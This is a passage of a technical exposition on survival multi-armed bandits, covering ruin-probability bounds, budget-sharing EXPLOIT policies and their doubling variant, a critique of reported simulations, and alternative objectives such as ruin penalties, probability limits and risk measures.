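If rewards can be any value between −1 and +1, the agent's last loss may take its budget below zero, so its total loss can be anything from B to B + 1. This uncertainty exists even with a single arm.

Let S_t be the total reward after t rounds from an arm with a positive mean. Since E[e^(−γX)] = 1, the expected value of e^(−γS_t) stays at 1 as play goes on, including when play stops at ruin. In runs that survive for ever, S_t grows without limit and this quantity tends to zero. In runs that end in ruin, it finishes between e^(γB) and e^(γ(B+1)). The probability of ruin must therefore satisfy

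e^(−γ(B+1)) ≤ P(τ < ∞) ≤ e^(−γB).

Riou and colleagues prove the upper limit this way and show that γ is still the exact rate of decline as B becomes large.

For example, suppose an arm pays +0.5 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Its exponent is about 0.89. With a budget of 1, the limits on the probability of ruin are 0.17 and 0.41, and the exact value is 0.375. The gambler's ruin formula doesn't apply, because the budget can jump over zero.

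The general version of Theorem 10 has the same form, but B + 1 replaces B:

no policy can be at or below exp(−(B + 1) Σ α_kγ_k) on every problem and strictly below it on some.

The extra unit comes from the repetition argument, in which each attempt may lose up to one unit more than its budget. An agent that makes n attempts with a budget of B each therefore needs nB + (n − 1) units in total. This lowers the benchmark, for example from 0.064 to 0.047 for the three arms and a budget of 9.

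Riou and colleagues think that this bound is most likely not tight, meaning that no policy can reach it. To reach it, a policy would have to overshoot zero by almost a full unit whenever it was ruined. A large overshoot is useful because losses below zero carry no penalty, but the policy may face arms whose losses bring the budget only just below zero. To avoid those arms, it would have to learn which rewards each arm can give, which is difficult with a small budget. The proof by Jensen's inequality supports their view, since it gives a bound with B plus the average overshoot in the imaginary problem in place of B + 1. That average is close to zero if all the rewards are very small.

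In the three-arm example, Riou and colleagues can guarantee a probability of ruin of at most 0.16 for policies that divide the budget equally, if the agent has to allow for any rewards between −1 and +1. The difference between this guarantee and the bound of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.011 per round in expected reward, nearly twice the 0.0062 lost by not knowing the arms when the rewards are known to be whole numbers. They describe the gap as equivalent to at most K + 1 units of budget, which is a small share of a budget of hundreds of units but a large share of a budget of 9. The exact bound for general rewards still seems to be unknown.

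## Policies that give each arm a share of the budget

When rewards are −1, 0 or +1, an agent can reach the lower bound on the probability of ruin by dividing its budget among the arms before play begins and dropping each arm once it has lost that arm's share. Riou and colleagues call the policies that follow this rule EXPLOIT.

The agent splits its budget B into positive whole-number shares B_1, …, B_K, one for each arm, so B must be at least K. Let S_k be the total reward that arm k has given so far. In each round the agent may pull only an arm for which B_k + S_k > 0. The agent may choose among these arms in any way, so EXPLOIT is a family of policies. A win on arm k increases how much the agent may later lose on that arm, but not on any other.

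In a clinical trial, the rule would give each drug its own limit on failures, so a bad drug could no longer end the testing of a good one.

### A few rounds by hand

Chance might as well settle an arm's rewards before play as during it, so imagine that each arm has a list of rewards and that each pull reveals the next entry. Suppose that B = 4 and that two arms have a share of 2 each. The list for arm 1 begins −1, +1, −1, −1, and the list for arm 2 begins −1, 0, +1. An agent that alternates between the arms gets these results:

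| Round | Arm | Reward | Left of arm 1's share | Left of arm 2's share | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

From round 8 onwards the agent may pull only arm 2. It has 2 units left, and it goes broke if losses ever outnumber wins by two in the rest of arm 2's list.

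Another agent might always pull the arm with the highest total reward so far, choosing arm 1 in a tie. With the same lists, it pulls arms 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and drops arm 1 after round 5. That leaves it with arm 2 and the same list, so in the long run it survives or goes broke just as the first agent does.

This second agent follows the EXPLOIT rule without tracking shares. While its budget is positive, its total reward is above −B, so at least one arm's total is above −B/K. If the budget were split equally, the arm with the highest total would therefore still have some of its share left.

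### Why the order of pulls does not change the risk

The budget always equals the sum of what is left in the arms' shares. No share can become negative, because rewards are never below −1 and the agent stops pulling an arm once its share is used up. The agent therefore goes broke only when every share is used up.

An arm's list is fatal if its running total ever reaches −B_k. If at least one list is not fatal, the agent can never use up that arm's share, so it is never ruined. If all the lists are fatal, each allows only a finite number of pulls, so the agent eventually uses up every share. Ruin therefore happens exactly when all the lists are fatal. The agent's choices don't change the lists, so they affect only how soon ruin comes.

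The lists are independent, so the probability of ruin is the product of the probabilities that each one is fatal. By the gambler's ruin formula, this is

p^EX = exp(−(B_1γ_1 + … + B_Kγ_K)),

which equals the lower bound with weights α_k = B_k/B. For the three arms used earlier, with B = 9 and three units each, this is again 0.064. If one of the arms never loses, its list can't be fatal, and the probability of ruin is zero.

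If a policy lets an arm exceed its share of the losses in even one losing history, its probability of ruin is higher than p^EX on some problem, so no policy outside the family reaches this bound on every problem.

### What a dropped arm costs

A good arm can lose its share in an unlucky start, and the agent then never pulls it again. Even if the agent later earns a thousand units from another arm, the policy doesn't let it risk any of them on the arm that lost three units early on.

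With the three arms and shares of 3, arm 1 pays best, but it has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 of losing its share if the agent keeps pulling it. Arm 2 loses its share with probability 0.125, and arm 3 is certain to lose its own. An agent that always ends up on the best arm still available gets one of three results:

| Result | Probability | Long-run reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 never loses its share | 0.488 | 0.10 |
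| Arm 1 loses its share, arm 2 does not | 0.448 | 0.05 |
| Every arm loses its share | 0.064 | 0 |

The policy's average reward is 0.0712 per round. The benchmark for survival regret is 0.0936, which is what the average would be if every surviving agent earned 0.1, but nearly half of them earn only 0.05. The policy's average is also lower than the 0.087 earned by an agent that happens to only ever pull arm 1, even though that agent goes broke twice as often.

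Proposition 17 in the paper by Riou and colleagues states this limit in general. Number the arms from the highest mean to the lowest, and let r_k be the probability that arm k, pulled for ever, loses its share. Then no EXPLOIT policy can earn more than

[(1 − r_1)μ_1 + r_1(1 − r_2)μ_2 + r_1r_2(1 − r_3)μ_3 + …] T + o(T).

Each term is an arm's mean multiplied by the probability that the arm keeps its share while every arm with a higher mean loses its own. The limit is below (1 − p^EX)μ*T whenever two arms have different positive means. If only one arm has a positive mean, dropping an arm does not reduce the reward by an amount of order T, because the agent goes broke anyway if it loses the positive-mean arm's share. The 0.6 and 0.4 arms are an example of this case, so the only risk with them is ruin.

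### EXPLOIT-UCB

Since every EXPLOIT policy has the same probability of ruin, the agent is free to choose among the permitted arms by whatever method earns most. EXPLOIT-UCB uses UCB for this. When B is a multiple of K, each round t has these steps:

1. List the arms whose total reward so far is at least −B/K + 1. These are the arms that still have some of their share.
2. For each arm on the list, add a bonus of √(6 ln(t − 1)/n) to its average reward, where n is the number of times the agent has pulled it. An arm that the agent has never pulled comes first.
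3. Pull the arm with the highest result.
4. If the list is empty, pull the arm with the highest average reward.

When rewards are −1, 0 or +1, the list becomes empty only at ruin. The fourth step merely extends the policy beyond ruin, so that its behaviour is well defined in endless play.

Riou and colleagues prove that EXPLOIT-UCB reaches the limit of Proposition 17. The reason is that UCB pulls an inferior arm only a sublinear number of times while a better one is available. So if arm 1 never loses its share, the agent spends almost all of its rounds on arm 1, and if it does, almost all on the next best arm that remains. They chose the number 6 in the bonus to simplify the proof. (A different approach is to keep every arm available and make UCB's bonus depend on the budget.)

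### Restarting with a larger notional budget

Dropping an unlucky arm makes sense while the budget is small, but there is no reason to keep excluding it once the budget is large. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE therefore gives every arm a new, larger share as the budget grows. Its one parameter, n, sets how long the agent waits before giving out new shares.

The agent starts with EXPLOIT-UCB and shares of B/K. When its budget first exceeds nB², it restarts EXPLOIT-UCB as if it had just begun with a budget of nB². Every arm, including those it had dropped, now has a share of nB²/K. When the budget first exceeds 2nB², the agent restarts again with shares of 2nB²/K, and it continues in this way at 3nB², 4nB² and so on. If the budget falls after a restart, the shares don't go back to their earlier size. (Despite the name, the thresholds rise in equal steps. "Doubling trick" is a general term for restarting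 a policy with a larger parameter.)

With the three arms, B = 9 and n = 1, the first restart comes when the budget passes 81. Each arm then has a share of 27. Arm 1 had a 0.512 probability of losing its first share of 3, but its probability of losing all 27 units is only 0.8^27, about 0.002. If it does, the agent tries it again after the budget passes 162.

### The extra risk from restarting

After the restart at jnB², the agent can go broke only if it loses every one of the new shares. Each new share is jnB times as large as the original one, so the probability of this is at most (p^EX)^(jnB). Adding up these probabilities for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, together with the risk before the first restart, gives the bound in Proposition 20:

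probability of ruin ≤ p^EX + (p^EX)^(nB) / (1 − (p^EX)^(nB)).

For the three arms with B = 9 and n = 1, the second term is almost exactly 0.064^9, or about one in 55 billion, so waiting longer before the first restart would bring almost no benefit. With B = 3, however, p^EX is 0.4 and the second term for n = 1 is 0.068, which is not negligible. Setting n = 10 reduces it to about one in a trillion. The choice of n therefore matters mainly when the budget is very small or the good arms win only slightly more often than they lose.

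### What the survivors earn

By Proposition 21, the surviving agents' average reward per round approaches μ* if n grows with T but more slowly than T^(1/4).

The proof uses the last restart before the budget reaches about T^(1/4). A surviving agent almost always reaches this point within T^(3/4) rounds, a negligible part of the horizon. Each arm then has a share of order T^(1/4), and the probability that the best arm ever loses its whole share shrinks exponentially in T^(1/4). The agent therefore runs UCB with the best arm available for nearly all the remaining rounds. The condition on n ensures that at least one restart happens by this point.

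The same argument applies when ruin is impossible. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE then has sublinear ordinary regret, so if an agent uses it out of unnecessary caution, its loss grows more slowly than T. EXPLOIT-UCB has linear regret here because it can still permanently abandon the best arm.

These results describe the limit, and at realistic horizons an agent can lose a lot while waiting for its first restart. Suppose the agent has lost its shares of arms 1 and 3 and earns 0.05 per round from arm 2. With n = 1 it needs about 1,600 rounds to pass the threshold of 81, and with n = 10 it needs about 16,000 rounds to pass 810. At T = 20,000, the recommended n = log T is about 10, so an agent that has dropped arm 1 can't use it again until four fifths of the horizon have passed. At T = 1,000,000, n is about 14 and the wait is about 22,600 rounds. Averaged over all agents, the loss from this wait is about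 500 units, while an agent that never restarts loses about 22,400.

### Pareto-optimality with a known horizon

Riou and colleagues prove that EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE with n = log T is Pareto-optimal when rewards are −1, 0 or +1 (Theorem 23). They present this result as their answer to the open problem of 2019. The proof combines the results on ruin and reward in three steps.

With n = log T, the extra risk in Proposition 20 tends to zero, so the policy earns (1 − p^EX)μ*T + o(T) on every problem. A rival policy can earn at most μ* per round before ruin and nothing afterwards. To earn more than this policy by an amount proportional to T on some problem, the rival must have a probability of ruin below p^EX there. But by the lower bound, its probability of ruin is then above p^EX on another problem, where it earns less by an amount proportional to T.

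The last step needs more care than it gets in the paper. The lower bound applies to one policy at a time, whereas the rival may use a different policy for each horizon, and so the problem on which it does worse might also change with the horizon. This can be repaired. There are only finitely many reward histories of any given length, so one can pick out infinitely many of the horizons at which the rival wins such that its early choices settle down to those of a single policy. One fixed problem on which that policy goes broke too often then works for all sufficiently long horizons in the selection. (The theorem also needs the correction made earlier to the definition of Pareto-optimality, which counts only the horizons at which the rival wins.)

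An agent that stakes its whole starting budget on arm 1 can pass the same test, so the theorem doesn't show that the budget-sharing policy is the only sensible one, or even a particularly good one. The policy's stronger guarantee is about reward, since its survival regret is sublinear on every problem. It achieves this with equal shares, so it doesn't need to favour any arm without evidence.

For a fixed n, Riou and colleagues prove a weaker statement, Theorem 22, and describe the policy as "almost" Pareto-optimal. According to the theorem, if a rival has a linear advantage on some problem, then on some problem its advantage per round is less than μ*x/(1 − x), where x = (p^EX)^(nB). As printed, this is true of any policy, because no rival can have an advantage of more than μ* per round, and μ*x/(1 − x) is greater than μ* when x is above one half, which happens if the best arm wins only slightly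 more often than it loses. The useful result is again the guaranteed reward, which for a fixed n is at least (1 − p^EX − x/(1 − x))μ* per round in the limit.

### Can an anytime policy be Pareto-optimal?

Setting n = log T requires the agent to know the horizon T. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no anytime policy, which must work without knowing T, is Pareto-optimal for all arms with rewards of −1, 0 and +1 (Conjecture 25). In support, they note that the informed agent's best time to switch arms also depends on T.

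The results above exclude many anytime policies. An agent that never exceeds its shares can't earn more than the limit in Proposition 17, so the doubling policy with n = log T and the same shares is never worse by a linear amount and is sometimes better. An anytime agent that exceeds its shares has a probability of ruin above p^EX on some problem, and the excess doesn't shrink as T grows. If its probability of ruin is also never below p^EX, the doubling policy beats it too. That leaves the anytime policies whose probability of ruin, for every choice of shares, is below p^EX on some problems and above it on others. To prove the conjecture, one would have to show that these can be beaten as well.

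If every reward is +1 or −1, the safest arm also has the highest expected reward, and Riou and colleagues say the difficulty does not arise. That is true for an agent that knows each arm's reward probabilities. An agent that has to learn them must still decide when its budget is large enough to risk trying a dropped arm again, and the best time depends on how many rounds remain.

### Rewards between −1 and +1

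With general rewards, the last loss on an arm can exceed what is left of its share by almost a full unit, and the excess comes out of the other arms' shares. The general version of EXPLOIT therefore drops an arm once its losses exceed B/K − 1. When the agent has dropped every arm, it uses up the remaining budget by pulling the arm with the highest total reward.

Most of the results carry over. The bound on the extra risk from restarting has the same form, and the survivors' average reward still approaches μ*. However, the last step in the proof of Theorem 23 fails because it needs an exact lower bound on the probability of ruin, which is missing here. Riou and colleagues conjecture that EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE is still Pareto-optimal for these rewards (Conjecture 31).

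Later in 2024, in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin still called the survival bandit an open problem. They studied a different objective, in which the agent tries to maximise its expected reward and minimise its probability of ruin. Progress on that objective wouldn't by itself settle either conjecture, since both conjectures concern Pareto-optimality in expected reward alone.

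### What the simulations found

Riou and colleagues ran each policy 200 times on the three arms, with B = 9 and T = 20,000. They compared EXPLOIT-UCB and three versions of the doubling policy with ordinary UCB and multinomial Thompson sampling, a version of Thompson sampling for rewards that take a few known values.

| Policy | Runs that ended in ruin | Average number of rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
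| UCB | 10% | 18,012 |
| Multinomial Thompson sampling | 30% | 14,030 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% | 18,907 |
| Doubling policy, n = 10 | 4.5% | 19,106 |
| Doubling policy, n = 1 | 8% | 18,408 |
| Doubling policy, n = 100 | 7.5% | 18,508 |

They report that the doubling policy had clearly the lowest survival regret with n = 10 and also did reasonably well with n = 1 and n = 100. They also report that EXPLOIT-UCB did about as badly as Thompson sampling because it explored too little.

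The ruin rates do not support a ranking of the four policies that use shares. The rates of 4.5% and 8% correspond to 9 and 16 runs out of 200, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 750 runs of each policy.

Theory predicts almost the same ruin rate for all four policies. Judging by the average number of rounds survived, the runs that ended in ruin lasted only about 100 to 130 rounds on average. At 0.1 per round, it takes about 700 rounds to reach even the lowest restart threshold, 81. Nearly all the ruin therefore happens before the policies begin to differ. Each policy's rate is thus an estimate of the same 6.4%, which is the rate across all four policies combined (51 of 800 runs).

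Thompson sampling clearly goes broke more often than this. UCB's rate of 10% is less conclusive, because 200 runs could produce it by chance even if the true rate were somewhat closer to 6.4%. The additional simulations in the appendix are stronger evidence against UCB. They used the same horizon and 200 runs, except for the last row below, which used 500. The table describes each arm by its probabilities of −1, 0 and +1, and the predicted rate is p^EX.

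| Arms | B | Predicted | EXPLOIT-UCB | Doubling policy, n = 10, 1, 100 | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.12, 0.48), (0.04, 0.88, 0.08), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 9 | 7.2% | 9% | 8%, 7%, 7% | 15% | 31% |
| (0.48, 0, 0.52), (0.04, 0.91, 0.05), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 9 | 40.3% | 40% | 52%, 56%, 54% | 57% | 75% |
| (0.45, 0, 0.55), (0.05, 0.85, 0.1), (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 9 | 6.8% | 7% | 4%, 8%, 6% | 9% | 18% |
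| The arms of the first row | 30 | 0.02% | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 1% |
| (0.495, 0, 0.505), (0.049, 0.9, 0.051), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 30 | 54.9% | 50% | 56%, 57%, 58% | 68% | 76% |

EXPLOIT-UCB stays close to the prediction in every row, and UCB goes broke more often wherever ruin is a serious risk. Caution helps less in the fourth row, where ruin is rare because the budget is 30 and the arms win much more than they lose. Thompson sampling had the lowest survival regret there.

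Riou and colleagues attribute the frequent ruin under Thompson sampling to its random choices. Their comparison with UCB doesn't isolate that cause, because the UCB bonus in the appendix was √(ln t/(2n)), a quarter of UCB1's usual bonus for rewards between −1 and +1. With the full bonus, UCB would have explored more in the early rounds and might have been ruined more often.

### Results that do not match the restart rule

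In the second row, the doubling policies went broke in 52% to 56% of runs. Proposition 20 bounds their probability of ruin at 40.3% for each of the three values of n. If the true probability were 40.3%, the chance of ruin in at least 52% of 200 runs would be less than one in a thousand.

The case n = 100 points to the same problem more directly. With B = 9, the first restart requires a budget of more than 8,100. An agent that earns 0.1 per round has about 2,000 units after 20,000 rounds, so under the stated rule it never restarts and chooses exactly as EXPLOIT-UCB does. Yet in the main experiment one of these two policies reportedly does reasonably well and the other does about as badly as Thompson sampling, and in the second row of the appendix their ruin rates are 54% and 40%. In the last row, even n = 1 requires a budget of more than 900, which is practically unreachable with arms that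 earn at most 0.01 per round, so all four policies should behave identically there too.

The reported ranking in the main experiment is also hard to explain. If we ignore what UCB loses while it learns, the restart rule implies an average total of about 1,840 units for n = 1, 1,510 for n = 10, and 1,420 for both EXPLOIT-UCB and n = 100. So n = 1 should do best by a wide margin, because it retries dropped arms ten times sooner than n = 10 and its additional risk of ruin is negligible. Over 200 runs, chance is unlikely to produce the clear win reported for n = 10.

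The most likely explanation is that the simulated doubling policies did not follow the restart rule as the text describes it. The proofs don't depend on the simulations, so the theorems are unaffected, but the experiments aren't evidence for choosing n = log T over n = 1. At this budget and horizon, the theory favours n = 1, which has the added advantage that the agent doesn't need to know the horizon.

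## Penalties, limits and risk measures for ruin

The policies that Riou and colleagues propose avoid ruin only because it ends the reward. A riskier policy that went broke one time in ten would still have a higher expected reward if it earned enough when it survived. An investor with creditors, or a doctor running a trial, may not want to accept that risk for the extra reward. Several other objectives therefore account for ruin or risk directly.

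### A price for ruin

One option is to charge the agent a fixed amount λ if it goes broke. Veroutis and Godin use this objective in their 2024 paper, where the agent tries to maximise

E[total reward] − λ × P(ruin).

The penalty λ is in units of reward. With λ = 100, the agent would give up one unit of expected reward to lower its probability of ruin by one percentage point.

Even with λ = 0, ruin has a price. Let p be a policy's probability of ruin, and suppose that its survivors earn μ* per round. The objective is then approximately

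(1 − p)μ*T − λp = μ*T − p(μ*T + λ),

so going broke costs μ*T + λ. The first part grows with the horizon and the second does not, which means that a fixed λ matters less and less as T grows.

In the three-arm example with a budget of 9, an agent that must commit to one arm should prefer arm 2, the safest, to arm 1, the best-paying, only if λ is more than about 0.28T. With λ = 10,000, it should choose arm 2 for horizons up to about 36,000 rounds and arm 1 for longer ones, although the arms and their probabilities of ruin are the same in both cases.

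Whether this is a fault depends on what λ stands for. If bankruptcy costs a fixed sum in legal fees, a large enough prospect of reward should outweigh it. If the designer wants the same caution at every horizon, λ has to grow in proportion to T.

For an informed agent that can switch arms, the ruin penalty λ mostly affects when it switches. At T = 20,000 and with no penalty, an agent that switches once from arm 2 to arm 1 should switch when its budget reaches 27. Going broke at that point would lose it about 2,000 units of future reward. Setting λ to 2,000 doubles that loss but raises the best switching level only to 30.

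Adding a penalty λ for ruin also doesn't restore sublinear regret. A fixed λ changes any policy's score by at most λ, which becomes negligible when divided by T, so the impossibility theorem still holds. Setting λ = cT increases the loss. In the proof for arms with rewards of +1 or −1, the policy loses at least δ in survival probability, and its shortfall per round rises from (2p_1 − 1)δ to (2p_1 − 1 + c)δ.

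### What the penalty did in a test

Veroutis and Godin's agent estimates each arm's value by resampling. It draws at random from the arm's past rewards to simulate what might happen next, including ruin. They tested it on eight arms with normally distributed rewards, a starting budget of 0.5 and a horizon of 500 rounds, with 1,000 runs per policy. The last column below divides the average final budget by the survival rate, which gives the survivors' average if the runs that went broke count as zero.

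| Policy | Survival rate | Average final budget | Average per surviving run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.195 | 0.809 | 4.1 |
| λ = 0 | 0.346 | 1.492 | 4.3 |
| λ = 100 | 0.736 | 1.838 | 2.5 |
| λ = 1,000 | 0.746 | 1.742 | 2.3 |

The agent with λ = 0 already survives much more often than UCB because its simulated futures stop earning when they reach the floor. An arm likely to exhaust the budget therefore gets a low value even without a penalty, whereas UCB ignores the budget. The two policies' survivors finish with similar budgets, so almost all of the improvement comes from surviving more often.

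With λ = 100, the survivors finish with about 40% less, but there are more than twice as many of them. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 makes no clear difference to survival, since a one-percentage-point gap is well within chance for 1,000 runs. A penalty of 100 is already many times what a survivor earns in 500 rounds, so both agents put survival first almost regardless of reward.

More surprisingly, the agent with λ = 100 gains more over its starting budget than the agent with λ = 0, averaging 1.34 units compared with 0.99, even though expected gain is all that the latter tries to maximise. The agent with λ = 0 must therefore be choosing badly, probably because its estimates are poor. Plain resampling can only repeat rewards that the agent has already seen, so an arm whose first two rewards were positive appears to carry no risk. A large λ can't correct an estimated ruin risk of zero, but it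 gives more weight to every estimate above zero, so it may offset a tendency to underestimate ruin. If so, λ is partly a correction for bad estimates, and we can't infer much from its best value in this test about how much anyone should dislike ruin.

### Lost users and unlimited losses

Recommender systems face a similar problem when a user may leave for good. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) treats engagement as the reward and adds no separate penalty for losing the user, as with λ = 0. The system is given the preferences of each type of user and how common each type is, but not the current user's type. It has to infer that by making recommendations, and a bad one may drive the user away. For a broad range of cases, the optimal policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. In the survival bandit, by contrast, an agent should postpone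 exploration until it has built up a reserve. A recommender has no reserve, and it learns about the user from the recommendations it makes anyway.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models users who can return after leaving. If a user stays away for D rounds on average, the system loses about μ*D per departure instead of μ*T. This loss doesn't grow with the horizon, so it is compatible with sublinear regret.

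Another approach includes the catastrophe in the reward and keeps ordinary regret as the objective. Liaw and Plaut (2025) do this in *Learning When Not to Learn* for systems such as self-driving cars, which cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well later. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at one familiar input, the origin.

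Their first theorem applies when the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the input's distance from the origin, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. UCB1 would therefore have infinite expected regret too, because it tries every action once.

The other theorem shows that even a cautious agent can have linear regret. Suppose that every input lies at distance T, and that committing either always gives a reward of +1 (the good case) or always gives 1 − LT (the bad case). The agent learns nothing by abstaining. If it never commits, its regret is T in the good case, and if it ever commits, its regret is at least LT − 1 in the bad case. When the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2. (The published proof also multiplies this bound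 by the smaller of two probabilities, which may be zero, but that factor is unnecessary.) The regret is linear for much the same reason as with λ = cT, because a single mistake adds regret proportional to the horizon.

### Exploring more as the budget grows

Instead of changing the objective, some researchers change how much UCB explores. Perotto, Pucel and Farges, in *Time is Budget*, let the current budget control exploration instead of the number of rounds played. With this change, UCB1's score for an arm that the agent has pulled n times becomes

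average reward + √(2 ln B_{t−1} / n).

After 100 rounds, an agent with 3 units left has an exploration bonus about half as large as UCB1's, while an agent with 2,000 units has a bonus about 1.3 times as large as UCB1's. If an agent survives, its budget eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it ends up exploring much like ordinary UCB.

In the seminar slides *Apprentissage et Planification sous Risque de Ruine*, Perotto (2022) describes a version that also uses the probability that an arm has a positive mean. He also suggests a safety threshold for the budget, below which the agent pulls an arm it knows to be good, if it has one. Otherwise it follows any ordinary bandit policy. This resembles the informed agent's rule of returning to the safest arm when the budget falls. But a learning agent doesn't know a good arm at the start, when the budget is often lowest and the rule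 would be most useful.

The budget-based policy survived in 20.4% of runs in Veroutis and Godin's test, compared with 19.5% for UCB, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test did not suit the policy, because the logarithm of 0.5 is negative and the formula above gives no usable bonus until the budget reaches 1. Any implementation needs an extra rule for smaller budgets. Perotto's own test used rewards of +1 and −1 and a starting budget of 20, and the abstract of *Time is Budget* reports good results.

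The formula also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the test. At a budget of 1 the bonus vanishes, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest average. An arm that has lost 3 units over 30 pulls has an average of −0.1, while an arm that lost 1 unit on its only pull has an average of −1. The agent therefore keeps pulling the first arm, although it has used up three times as much of the budget. The formula doesn't limit the total loss on each arm, which is how the budget-sharing policies reach the lower bound on ruin.

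*Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) tests another variant of UCB on the survival bandit. It reports the survival rate and the budget separately. This avoids choosing λ, but it can't rank two policies when one survives more often and the other earns more.

### A limit on the probability of ruin

Regulators and risk managers usually prefer a limit to a price. The agent then maximises expected reward subject to

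P(ruin) ≤ δ,

with δ equal to 5%, for example. No policy can guarantee this for every set of arms, because all the arms may lose money. Riou and colleagues note that if no single arm offers any chance of survival, no policy does either.

If rewards are −1, 0 or +1 and no arm has a positive mean, the expected budget never rises from one round to the next. The budget also cannot fall below zero, and a process with these two properties must settle at some final value. A whole-number budget settles only if it stops changing. As long as the agent keeps pulling arms that sometimes lose, the budget can stop changing only at zero, so ruin is certain and no δ below 1 is achievable.

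Limiting only the avoidable risk also fails, whatever the budget, though it might seem fairer. Avoidable risk is the amount by which a policy's probability of ruin exceeds that of an informed agent. Suppose one arm wins with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Let Δ = (1 − p)/p. An informed agent goes broke with probability Δ^B. By the lower bound proved earlier, any other agent goes broke with probability at least Δ^(B/2) in one of the two orders. Choosing p so that Δ^(B/2) is one half makes the informed agent's probability one quarter, so no policy can keep its avoidable risk below 25 percentage points on every problem.

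With B = 20, the arms that do this win 51.7% and 48.3% of the time. A larger budget only moves these win rates closer to 50%. With ten arms, the same calculation gives a gap of 70 percentage points in the probability of ruin. If B = 20 and one arm wins 53.2% of the time while the other nine win 46.8%, an agent that knows which arm is best goes broke about 8% of the time. Any agent without that knowledge goes broke at least 77% of the time for at least one choice of the best arm.

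A limit becomes achievable once the designer assumes that at least one arm is good enough. Suppose that rewards are +1 or −1 and at least one of K arms wins 60% of the time or more. Keeping the probability of ruin at or below δ then requires a budget of at least

K × ln(1/δ) / ln 1.5.

For δ = 5% and two arms, this comes to 14.8, so the agent needs at least 15 units. Fifteen is enough if the agent tosses a coin to choose which arm gets 8 units and gives the other arm 7. For ten arms, 75 units are enough and fewer than 74 are not. An agent that knew which arm was good would need only 8. In this form, the promise that the probability of ruin is at most 5% applies only if a good arm exists.

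A Bayesian designer can limit the average probability of ruin under a prior instead. The prior probability that every arm loses money then sets a minimum for δ. If that probability is 10%, no policy can satisfy a limit of 5%.

An agent that quits in time can't go broke, but it still gives up future reward. Perotto's slides describe a gambler with one arm of unknown quality who may stop at any time and keep what is left. Under the "Loss-n" strategy, the gambler quits after falling n units below the starting budget B. If n is smaller than B, this satisfies any limit on ruin. But a gambler who starts with 10 units and quits after losing 3 has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of abandoning an arm that wins 60% of the time. The rule only moves the floor at which the gambler loses future reward from 0 to 7 units.

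A limit may also have little effect on an agent that knows its arms. In the three-arm example with T = 20,000, an informed agent that switches once, at a budget of 27, goes broke with a total probability of about 0.44%. A limit makes this agent more cautious only if it is between 0.2% and 0.44%. A higher limit changes nothing, and a lower one is impossible to satisfy because even playing only the safest arm is riskier than that.

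### Risk measures for a single reward

A large literature on risk-averse bandits replaces the mean reward of an arm with a measure that also counts risk. For an arm with mean μ and variance σ², the usual choices are:

- mean-variance, σ² − ρμ, where lower is better and ρ sets the weight of the mean
- value at risk at level α, the reward that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest
- conditional value at risk at level α, the average of the worst share α of outcomes
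- the Sharpe ratio, μ/σ.

The first three require choosing ρ or α, and all four describe a single pull. *Open Problem* asked whether the survival bandit could be reduced to a risk-averse bandit. Perotto and colleagues argued in 2021 that it cannot, because risk-averse bandits have no notion of ruin and equate safety with steady rewards.

Two arms show the difference. A busy arm always wins or loses one unit, and a quiet arm usually pays nothing.

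| | Busy arm | Quiet arm |
|---|---|---|
| P(−1), P(0), P(+1) | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.79, 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Value at risk, α = 20% | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 20% | −1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of ruin if pulled for ever, B = 9 | 0.026 | 0.424 |

The quiet arm has less than a quarter of the busy arm's variance, and it scores better on value at risk and conditional value at risk at the 20% level. It also scores better on mean-variance unless ρ is above about 3.9. Yet it is 16 times as likely to ruin the agent, because its wins barely outnumber its losses. These rankings also depend on the level chosen. By conditional value at risk, the arms are equal for α up to 10%, the quiet arm is better between 10% and 70%, and the busy arm is better above 70%.

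If rewards are always +1 or −1, variance is even less informative. It equals 1 − μ², so an arm that wins 95% of the time has the same variance as one that loses 95% of the time.

Over a long path, the risk of ruin depends roughly on the variance per unit of mean reward. The ruin exponent γ solves E[e^(−γX)] = 1, and expanding the exponential for small γ gives γ ≈ 2μ/E[X²], which is close to 2μ/σ² when the mean is small. The busy arm has 4.8 units of variance for each unit of mean reward, and the quiet arm has 21.

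The Sharpe ratio ranks these two arms correctly but misranks others, because it divides by σ instead of σ². A third arm that pays +1 with probability 0.02 and −1 with probability 0.005 has a Sharpe ratio of 0.10, half that of the busy arm, yet with B = 9 it ruins the agent only about once in 262,000 runs.

One measure of a single reward does control ruin. If an arm satisfies

E[e^(−θX)] ≤ 1, with θ = ln(1/δ)/B,

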